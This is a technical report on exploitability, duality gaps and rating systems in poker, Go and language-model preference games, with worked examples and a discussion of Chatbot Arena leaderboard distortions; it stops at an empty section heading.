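# Exploitability measurement in poker and Go as a precedent for preference games

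## Best responses, exploitability and preference games

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. People who build game-playing programs use it alongside match results because a program can win most of its matches and still have a weakness that makes it lose consistently to the right opponent. Poker researchers have computed exploitability exactly for one large variant and found lower bounds for it in larger ones. Nobody can compute it for Go, but researchers have trained weak programs that reliably beat superhuman Go engines.

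Language model researchers have since adopted exploitability as a measure. Developers often train these models on comparisons, in which a person (or a second model that stands in for people) reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Some researchers treat the comparison as a game between two models, where each scores when the judge prefers its answer, and they grade a model by how badly the best possible rival would beat it. They use the same definitions as poker researchers, apart from small differences in scale that can easily cause errors.

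### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates most of the vocabulary. Two players choose at the same time; rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every round, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. A player who always makes the same choice follows a pure strategy, and one who chooses at random with fixed probabilities follows a mixed strategy. The payoff of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff, the average over many rounds.

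A best response is a strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent strategy. In an example from *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023), the opponent plays rock 1/6 of the time, paper 1/3 and scissors 1/2. Rock earns 0 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/6, scissors also earns 1/6, and paper loses 1/3. Rock and scissors are therefore both best responses, and so is any mixture of the two. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so no mixture can do better than the best pure strategy. A search for a best response therefore only needs to consider pure strategies.

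A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each option a third of the time. The University of Edinburgh's *Nash equilibrium and zero sum games* (2025) states in its central proposition that testing pure deviations is enough to verify an equilibrium. Against the equal mixture, rock, paper and scissors each have an expected payoff of 0, so neither player can gain by deviating.

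Sagnol and Borndörfer (2013), in *Lecture #2 Notes*, prove that the equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are exactly those with the best worst-case payoff. The payoff that the first player can guarantee with such a strategy is the value of the game. The second player can also hold the first to that amount, so the value is a single number for both. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player must randomise to guarantee it because every pure choice loses to some other choice.

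The value is 0 in every symmetric zero-sum game, where the two players have the same options and payoffs. The online reference post *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games* explains that this is because a player who was losing at the equilibrium could copy the opponent's strategy and break even. Many real games are not symmetric. For example, White moves first in chess, and the two seats in poker bet in a different order. Tossing a coin for seats or swapping them after every hand restores the symmetry.

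### Exploitability, NashConv and the duality gap

Exploitability compares a strategy's worst case with the value of the game. For a player in seat i with strategy σᵢ, the poker researchers Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as

exploitability(σᵢ) = vᵢ − uᵢ(σᵢ, b(σᵢ)),

where vᵢ is the value of the game for that seat, b(σᵢ) is the opponent's best response, and uᵢ is the resulting payoff to player i. Always playing rock has exploitability 0 − (−1) = 1. Nachbar's uneven mixture has exploitability 1/6, and the equal mixture has exploitability 0.

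A poker program needs a strategy for both seats, σ₁ and σ₂, so Johanson and colleagues average over the two:

exploitability(σ) = [u₁(b(σ₂), σ₂) + u₂(σ₁, b(σ₁))] / 2.

The first term in the brackets is what a best responder wins from the program in seat 1, and the second is what a best responder wins in seat 2. The value of the game no longer appears in the formula, which is fortunate because finding it is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*).

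The algebra behind the disappearance is short. Add the shortfalls in the two seats and the values appear as v₁ + v₂, which is zero in a zero-sum game. Take a program whose worst-case result is a loss of 30 chips per game in seat 1 and a win of 10 in seat 2. If seat 1 is worth an unknown v, then seat 2 is worth −v. The shortfalls are v + 30 and −v − 10, and they add up to 20 whatever v is. The program's exploitability is 10 chips per game. (The same figures even confine the value: neither shortfall can be negative, so v lies between −30 and −10.)

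The undivided sum, 20 in this case, has two names. Poker papers call it NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms, defines NashConv as the sum over players of what each would gain by switching to a best response, and exploitability as that sum divided by the number of players. It counts each player's gain from the current payoff and not from the game value, which can change the individual terms but not the total, since current payoffs also sum to zero. Optimisation researchers write the same quantity as a duality gap:

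gap(σ₁, σ₂) = max u₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − min u₁(σ₁, σ₂′),

with the maximum over all strategies σ₁′ and the minimum over all σ₂′. The second player's gain is the first player's loss, so subtracting the minimum of u₁ is the same as adding the maximum of u₂. The gap and NashConv are therefore equal, and exploitability is half of either.

Papers use the name exploitability for both the average and the sum. *Student of Games* (2021) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) use it for the average, while *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses it for the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a study reproducing earlier results, had to convert between the two because some of the original papers reported one and some the other. A program that always plays rock scores 1 by the average and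 2 by the sum, so a twofold difference between papers may come only from the definition. This report uses exploitability for the average and duality gap for the sum.

Exploitability measures the size of a player's worst loss, but not how hard that loss is for an opponent to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because a best response beats each of them every time.

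### The preference game

In a preference game, two players answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines P(y ≻ y′ | x) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x. The probabilities in the two directions add up to 1, so an answer compared with itself scores 1/2. A language model is a policy, the machine-learning word for a strategy, and assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. The payoff to policy π against policy π′ is P(π ≻ π′), the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts and over answers drawn from the two policies.

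The payoffs sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 1/2 from both payoffs makes it zero-sum without changing the best responses or equilibria. The original game is also symmetric, so its value is 1/2, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

Treating preferences as a game allows for populations whose preferences don't form a ranking. Giving each answer a single score and training the model towards the highest score forces those preferences into one. Munos and colleagues give a case with three answers and three equally common types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. In the population as a whole, answer 2 beats 1, answer 1 beats 3 and answer 3 beats 2, each with probability 2/3. There is no best answer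 to train towards, but there is an equilibrium in which the model gives each answer a third of the time.

The duality gap takes a simple form in this game. For a single policy π, which plays both seats,

gap(π) = max P(π′ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π″).

Since P(π ≻ π″) = 1 − P(π″ ≻ π), the opponent that minimises the first quantity maximises P(π″ ≻ π). The second term is therefore 1 − max P(π′ ≻ π), and

gap(π) = 2 · max P(π′ ≻ π) − 1.

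*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses this form in its proofs, with a best response that gives one answer with certainty. Exploitability is half the gap, which equals the best opponent's win rate minus 1/2. A gap of 0.1 therefore means that the best opponent wins 55% of comparisons, and a gap of 1 means that it wins all of them.

With many prompts, the best response picks the strongest answer to each prompt separately, and the overall gap is the average of the gaps on the individual prompts. This average can hide a large gap on a single prompt. If 100 prompts are equally likely, a policy that is unbeatable on 99 of them but loses every comparison on the other has an overall gap of only 0.01.

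### A worked example with three answers

Take one prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The payoffs to the answer in each row are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, chosen so that each answer wins exactly half the time against it. Relative to a win rate of one half, A gains 0.2 against B and loses 0.1 against C, so 0.2b − 0.1c = 0 and c = 2b. B loses 0.2 against A and gains 0.2 against C, so a = c. The probabilities add up to 1, so 5b = 1 and the equilibrium is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

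Against this mixture, A wins with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for B and C. Since no single answer beats the mixture more than half the time, no policy that mixes them can either.

For any other policy, the gap follows from the highest of three win rates:

| Policy | A wins | B wins | C wins | Best response | Duality gap | Exploitability |
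|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | C | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.533 | 0.5 | 0.467 | A | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any | 0 | 0 |

For the uniform mixture, A wins (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.4)/3 = 0.533 of comparisons, so the gap is 2 × 0.533 − 1, or about 0.067. Even without tuning the proportions, mixing removes most of the gap.

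The best response to always answering A is always answering C, which has twice the gap of the policy it beats. A successful attacker can therefore be more exploitable than its target, because it only has to beat that one policy.

Most practical work adds a penalty to the game. Each player loses β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between its policy and a reference policy, usually the language model from which training started. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the formula for the gap still holds when the penalised payoff replaces the win rate. The best response changes from a single answer to a reweighted version of the reference policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) shows that it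 multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The penalised gap therefore differs from the original gap. Suppose the reference policy is the uniform mixture of A, B and C and the penalty is very large. The penalised equilibrium is then almost exactly the uniform mixture. Its penalised gap is zero, but its gap against an opponent free of the penalty is about 0.067.

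### Exact values, lower bounds and upper bounds

All the gaps in the table are exact, because with three answers one can try every reply. A language model can produce too many answers to try them all, and large games have too many strategies, so in those cases one can only bound the gap from one side.

Any opponent gives a lower bound on the gap, because the best response does at least as well against π. If some π′ beats π with probability 0.6, the gap is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. When the win rate is estimated from a sample, the bound has sampling error too. For example, 600 wins in 1,000 independent comparisons give an estimated bound of 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.26. An opponent found by search or training to beat π is an approximate best response.

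A failed attack is much less informative. Suppose a tester attacks the policy that always answers A and tries only B. B wins 30% of the time, so the formula returns −0.4. The tester learns nothing from this, because the gap is always at least zero. The true gap is 0.2, which the tester would have found by trying C.

An upper bound has to cover opponents that nobody has tried. Suppose the tester has not measured C against A but can show that C wins at most 65% of the time. Then no reply to A wins more than 65%, and the gap is at most 0.3. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) generalize this reasoning in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*. They explore part of a game and set lower and upper limits on the payoffs each unexplored branch could contain. Then they compute best responses, assuming that every unexplored branch turns out as well as possible for the deviating player. If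 even these deviations gain little, the strategy has low exploitability in the full game, and anyone can check the result without exploring the rest.

The method often works with a small part of the game, but not always. Zhang and Sandholm construct a counterexample from repeated matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. When only one player learns the other's past choices, any certificate with a small error must cover nearly the whole game tree.

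Only an exact value or an upper bound on exploitability can certify that a strategy is safe against every opponent. A high lower bound shows that the strategy is unsafe, but a low one may mean either that the strategy is robust or that the attacker was poor. Even a certificate applies only to the strategy and payoffs used in the calculation. If developers retrain the policy or replace the judge that decides which answer wins, they need to measure exploitability again.

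## Why ratings and match results do not reveal exploitability

Match results are the usual evidence that one program is stronger than another. They also give a lower bound on exploitability, but the bound is useful only if one of the opponents could exploit the program. The weak programs that beat superhuman Go engines, for example, did not exist until researchers trained them. Ratings discard even more information, because they reduce all of a player's results to something close to an average. In limit poker, where researchers can compute exploitability exactly, ranking programs by exploitability gives a different order from ranking them by tournament results.

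### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

An Elo rating is a single number for each player, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. After every game, each player's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard values of K as 16 or 32.

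The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength s, and player i beats player j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). This is the Elo formula with s = 10^(r/400), where r is the player's Elo rating. In practice, people use Elo to update ratings game by game and Bradley–Terry to fit a whole set of results at once.

Both versions assume that skill is transitive, meaning that if A is the favourite against B and B is the favourite against C, then A must be the favourite against C. They also assume that odds multiply, so if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

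The answers A, B and C from the worked example violate both assumptions. If each answer is a player in a tournament where every pair meets equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 45%. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the ratings here depend only on these averages. They are about +23 for A, 0 for B and −23 for C. The Elo formula then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time.

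Someone who trusted these ratings would always answer A. Mixing the three answers evenly wins only 50% on average against A, B and C, but it is about a third as exploitable as always answering A (0.033 versus 0.1).

Many different sets of win rates lead to the same ratings. In every row of this table, A, B and C have ratings of +23, 0 and −23:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Exploitability of always answering A |
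|---|---|---|---|
| 53.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.3 |

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues separate the part of a win-rate table that ratings can describe from the part they can't. They convert each win rate p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that an even match scores 0 and swapping the players flips the sign. A player's rating is its average log odds against the whole field, itself included. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the table, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

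In the worked example, the log odds are 0.85 for A against B, 0.85 for B against C and −0.41 for A against C. The players' averages are 0.15 for A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C. Subtracting the difference in averages from each pair's log odds leaves an even cycle, with 0.70 for A over B, B over C and C over A. This cyclic part accounts for about 92% of the table's sum of squares. Elo can reproduce a table exactly only when the cyclic part is zero, meaning that the log odds around every loop of three players add up to zero.

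Balduzzi and colleagues examined a cycle in published results for eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. A version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version with a policy network (which suggests moves) 70% of the time. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings for the eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each player two extra numbers to describe cyclic effects, predicted the right one in all three.

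The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. Always answering A then has an exploitability of zero, but the log odds around the loop add up to 2.94, more than the 2.10 in the worked example. B also gets the highest rating even though it loses to A, because it wins 67.5% on average to A's 60%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are like this, transitive but not additive in the way Elo requires.

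Elo can still forecast results well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that results in real games do not follow a fixed Bradley–Terry model, but that Elo and similar systems predict the next result better than more complex ones in data from chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and other games. These forecasts do not measure exploitability because they cover only opponents who play, and exploitability depends on an opponent who may never have played.

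### Duplicated opponents and Nash averaging

A player's average also depends on who else is in the pool. If a second copy of C enters the tournament, A's average falls from 55% to 50% and B's rises from 50% to 57%. B now leads, although no head-to-head win rate has changed and always answering B is twice as exploitable as always answering A. A developer could therefore inflate a program's rating by entering many copies of an opponent that it beats.

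Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to solve this problem. They set up a second game, in which two players each pick an entrant from the pool and the payoff is the log odds that one's entrant beats the other's. An entrant's rating is its average log odds against the equilibrium mixture of entrants. (If there are several equilibria, they take the one that spreads probability most evenly.)

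In the example, the equilibrium is about 40% A, 19% B and 40% C, and all three get a rating of zero. If there are two copies of C, each takes half of C's share and the ratings stay the same.

Nash averaging doesn't measure exploitability either, because it compares each entrant with a balanced field rather than its own worst opponent. A, B and C all have a rating of zero, although they are not equally exploitable. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that the method is only as good as its data, and that a slight change in the results can change the equilibrium abruptly. In one of their examples, a player's advantage grows until the equilibrium is split evenly between that player and one other. Any further growth moves all the probability to the first player.

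### The spinning-top claim

Ratings would be a better guide to the strongest players if cycles became rarer as skill rose. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy playing have this property. The paper compares such a game to a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. Few strategies lose to everything, many strategies of middling skill counter one another, and cycling decreases again towards equilibrium play.

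To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues find the equilibrium of a table of results and put every strategy it uses into one cluster. They remove those strategies and repeat until none are left. A large cluster indicates a lot of cycling at that level of skill. For most games, they generated about 1,000 players by running search programs at different strengths and with different random seeds, including some that tried to lose. All nine real-world games they tested showed the spinning-top shape, but even in Go on a 3×3 board, the strongest strategies still formed clusters of more than one.

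"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Players in this cycle use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. These strategies are weak, so they belong in the wide middle of the spinning top.

A popular game whose clusters stay large or grow towards the top would be evidence against the claim. Czarnecki and colleagues found this pattern in Blotto, a game from the theoretical literature in which stronger play means mixing over more and more strategies, but they do not count it as a counterexample because people don't play it for enjoyment. A very strong player that reliably loses to a weak one would also be evidence against the claim. This has happened in Go, where a superhuman engine beats amateurs, amateurs beat a program trained against the engine, and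 that program beats the engine.

Whether the Go case refutes the claim depends on what "skill" means. If it means a high rating, the engine is a counterexample. If it means closeness to equilibrium, the engine was never highly skilled, so the claim could still be true. But in that case the claim gives no reason to think that highly rated players are hard to exploit.

The tests would probably have missed such a case anyway. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, and ordinary search programs don't look for the weaknesses of one particular opponent. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess data, but it treated each band of Elo ratings as a single strategy, so the averaging would hide an individual player who exploits another.

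### Cycles in language-model comparisons

With language models, the players can be single answers or whole policies, and policies can form a cycle even when the answers have a perfect ranking. *NashLLMs* (Munos, 2024) gives an example based on dice. The first policy picks uniformly at random from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. If the higher number wins, the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

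These policies have identical ratings, and a tournament among them shows only that each has an exploitability of at least 0.056. But a policy that always answers 9 beats the first 83% of the time and the other two every time. The true exploitabilities of the three policies are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5.

Cycles among answers matter to developers who train reward models, which give each answer a single score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such a score can match every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. This is a loop of answers in which a majority prefers each answer to the next. They also prove that, with n answers and at least three people judging them, the probability of a cycle is at least

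1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

The proof assumes that each person ranks all the answers strictly and consistently. It also assumes that each ranking is an independent random draw from all n! possible rankings, a condition called impartial culture. Liu, Long and colleagues defend this condition for subjective questions, on which opinions can vary widely. It poorly describes questions where most people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In their simulation with only three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide opinion produced a cycle.

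The theorem also concerns only whether a cycle exists, not how large it is. If 10,000 people rank answers at random, nearly every pair will be within two percentage points of an even split, so no answer will lose badly to another. A cycle may not affect the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes, so always giving the fourth answer has an exploitability of zero.

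Votes on real models come mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose between them. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in the site's votes on tasks involving images, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model in that comparison. Each of the other datasets tested also had one model that beat all the others, so any cycles were among the models below it.

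*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found a cyclic part in Chatbot Arena votes that was too large to be sampling noise. This doesn't prove that people's preferences are cyclic. Xing shows that the log odds can fail to add up simply because voters examine some pairs more carefully than others, even if every majority favours the better option. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) holds that preferences have both a transitive and a cyclic part, and its preference model represents them separately. It suggests that people share a general ranking for qualities such as safety and truthfulness, while differences in style and length create loops.

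Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the preferences of language models used as judges. They compared models in groups of three on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, and the order of the answers affected at least one of its judgements on more than 96% of instructions. Both judges are now old, and a better judge may be more consistent.

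Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time. Deviations of this size were enough to reorder the models when Xu and colleagues changed the baseline model that all the others played.

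This evidence suggests that cycles between existing models are small, at least near the top. But a model that beats every rival can still be very exploitable, because an opponent can combine the rivals' best answers. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. Model M beats model N 100% of the time on the first prompt and 20% on the second, and beats model O 20% of the time on the first and 100% on the second. M therefore beats each rival 60% of the time overall. But a policy that copies O on the first prompt and N on the second beats M 80% of the time, so M's exploitability is at least 0.3.

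### Distortions of arena leaderboards

Leaderboard scores can also be unreliable measures of average performance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points.

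Access to Arena data also helps a model win. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on Arena-style prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

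Very few votes may decide which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both of the removed votes, the version that moved up had lost to a small open model.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind Nash averaging to leaderboards. It adds a player who chooses the prompt and scores by separating the other two players' models, and it rates each model by how well it does at an equilibrium of this three-player game. With 17 models and 500 prompts, the ranking was close to Elo's. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 copies, the model had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed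 first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and the researchers caution that it may have favoured its own answers.) The method corrects for repeated prompts, but it rates only the 17 models in the pool, and a new model trained to beat the leader could still do so.

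## Exact worst-case measurement in limit poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is the poker variant in which researchers can compute exploitability exactly. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means that the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four per round. Each player gets two private cards and bets. Three public cards follow, then a fourth and a fifth, with a round of betting after each deal. If neither player folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

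Before each hand, one player pays a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. Researchers measure results in milliblinds per game (mb/g), or thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a full big blind in the other, an average of 750 mb/g. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mb/g.

### Making the calculation feasible

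The standard way to compute a best response visits every state of the game once. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues put the number of states at 9.17 × 10^17, which would take ten years to examine at three billion states per second. An exact count in Johanson (2013), *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, is 3.16 × 10^17, which would still take more than three years at that rate.

The best responder knows the program's strategy but can't see its cards. To value an action, it must consider every hand the program might hold and weight each by its reach probability, the probability that the program gets that hand and then plays as it has so far. Johanson and colleagues sped up this calculation in four ways without changing the result.

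The main improvement is to reuse the reach probabilities, which one-card poker can illustrate. Suppose the program holds card A or B and its opponent holds X or Y, all with equal probability. A beats both X and Y, while B beats Y but loses to X. Each player has put in one chip, and the program now bets a second chip, which it does every time with A and half the time with B. The reach probabilities are therefore 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. The opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call and win or lose two:

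| Opponent's card | Value of calling | Value of folding | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = −1/2 | −3/4 | call |
| Y | −2 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = −3/2 | −3/4 | fold |

Both rows use the same reach probabilities because the program can't see the opponent's card, so it bets the same way against X and Y. The standard method looks these numbers up again for each card. Johanson and colleagues instead walk through the public tree, which contains only what both players can see. They pass the list of reach probabilities (1/2, 1/4) down the tree and return a list of values (−1/2, −3/4), one for each card the opponent might hold. Where the best responder acts, they keep the highest value for each card separately. Where the program acts or new cards appear, they add the lists together.

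In Texas hold'em a player can have 1,326 different pairs of private cards, so one lookup can replace as many as 1,326 separate lookups. Lookups are slow when a strategy takes up many gigabytes of disk, and the researchers estimate that making fewer of them sped up the calculation by a factor of about 110.

They also found a faster way to compare final hands. With five public cards on the table, each player could have any of 1,081 hands, which makes more than a million pairs to compare. Sorting the hands by strength avoids most of these comparisons. The algorithm then goes through the best responder's hands from weakest to strongest, keeping running totals of the probability that the program's hand is weaker, equal or stronger.

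These totals include impossible cases in which both players hold the same card. The algorithm subtracts the program's hands that contain either of the best responder's two cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. This leaves 1,081 − 46 − 46 + 1 = 990 possible hands. The evaluation runs 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.

The algorithm also treats deals as one if they differ only in which suit is which, because a two of hearts is worth the same as a two of spades until other cards make one suit more useful. This reduces the 22,100 possible sets of three public cards to 1,755 and makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The algorithm weights each remaining deal by the number of deals it represents. The result is exact only if the program also plays equivalent hands the same way.

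Finally, the researchers divided the work among many processors. Seven betting sequences lead from the first round to the second, so there are 7 × 1,755 = 12,285 subgames for each seat and 24,570 in total. Since the program's strategy is fixed, each subgame can be solved independently, using only the reach probabilities at its start. At about 4.5 minutes each, they take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

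### The 2010 competition programs

Several teams from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition helped Johanson and colleagues measure their programs. The results include each program's average winnings against Rockhopper, the winner of the competition's run-off event:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mb/g) | Exploitability (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (run-off version) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
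| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat four of the other programs by less than 10 mb/g, although their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mb/g. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO won the bankroll event, which rewards total winnings, because it gave up worst-case safety to win more from weak opponents.

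The least exploitable program can also win a competition. Johanson (2016) reports in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that Slumbot won both events in 2012 and was the least exploitable of the four programs measured that year, at 91 mb/g.

Even Hyperborean's 135 mb/g is more than 2.5 times what a professional hopes to win. However, Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win this much without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

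### Finer abstractions

Most of these programs approximated an equilibrium of a smaller game, called an abstraction. A typical abstraction sorts hands into buckets by their chance of winning, and a strategy must treat all the hands in a bucket alike. With five buckets, each contains about 265 of the 1,326 starting hands. *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) describes a five-bucket abstraction with 3.6 million information sets, which are the situations a player can tell apart. The full game has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, even after merging equivalent suits.

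The most popular way to solve an abstraction is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Two strategies play each other repeatedly. At every decision point, the algorithm records each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret.

If the players' average regrets are below ε₁ and ε₂, neither can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by deviating from the average of the strategies played so far. After T rounds, each player's average regret is at most

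Δ|I|√|A| / √T,

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| is the player's number of information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

This guarantee applies only to the abstract game. Poker researchers had assumed that a finer abstraction would also give a less exploitable strategy in the real game. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, disproved this in Leduc hold'em, a toy game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. They solved the game with different abstractions for the two players and measured the first player's exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

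| What the first player can distinguish | What the opponent can distinguish | First player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Kings from other cards | Kings from other cards | 272 |
| Everything | Kings from other cards | 349 |
| Kings from other cards | Everything | 69 |
| Everything | Everything | 0 |

The first player's strategy became worse when that player had full information but trained against an opponent that still could not tell jacks from queens. Giving the opponent full information reduced the first player's exploitability from 272 to 69, even though the first player still used the coarse abstraction.

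Johanson and colleagues found that such reversals were not common in limit hold'em. They tried four ways of sorting hands into buckets, and in all four, exploitability fell as the abstraction grew, though with diminishing returns. The exploitability of the University of Alberta's competition entries also fell, from 298 mb/g in 2007 to 135 in 2010.

The 2009 entry was an exception, with an exploitability of 441 mb/g. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, attribute this to strategy grafting, which solves an abstraction in separate fragments. Grafting allowed a much finer abstraction and improved match results, but it gave no guarantee about exploitability.

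### Overfitting to the abstract game

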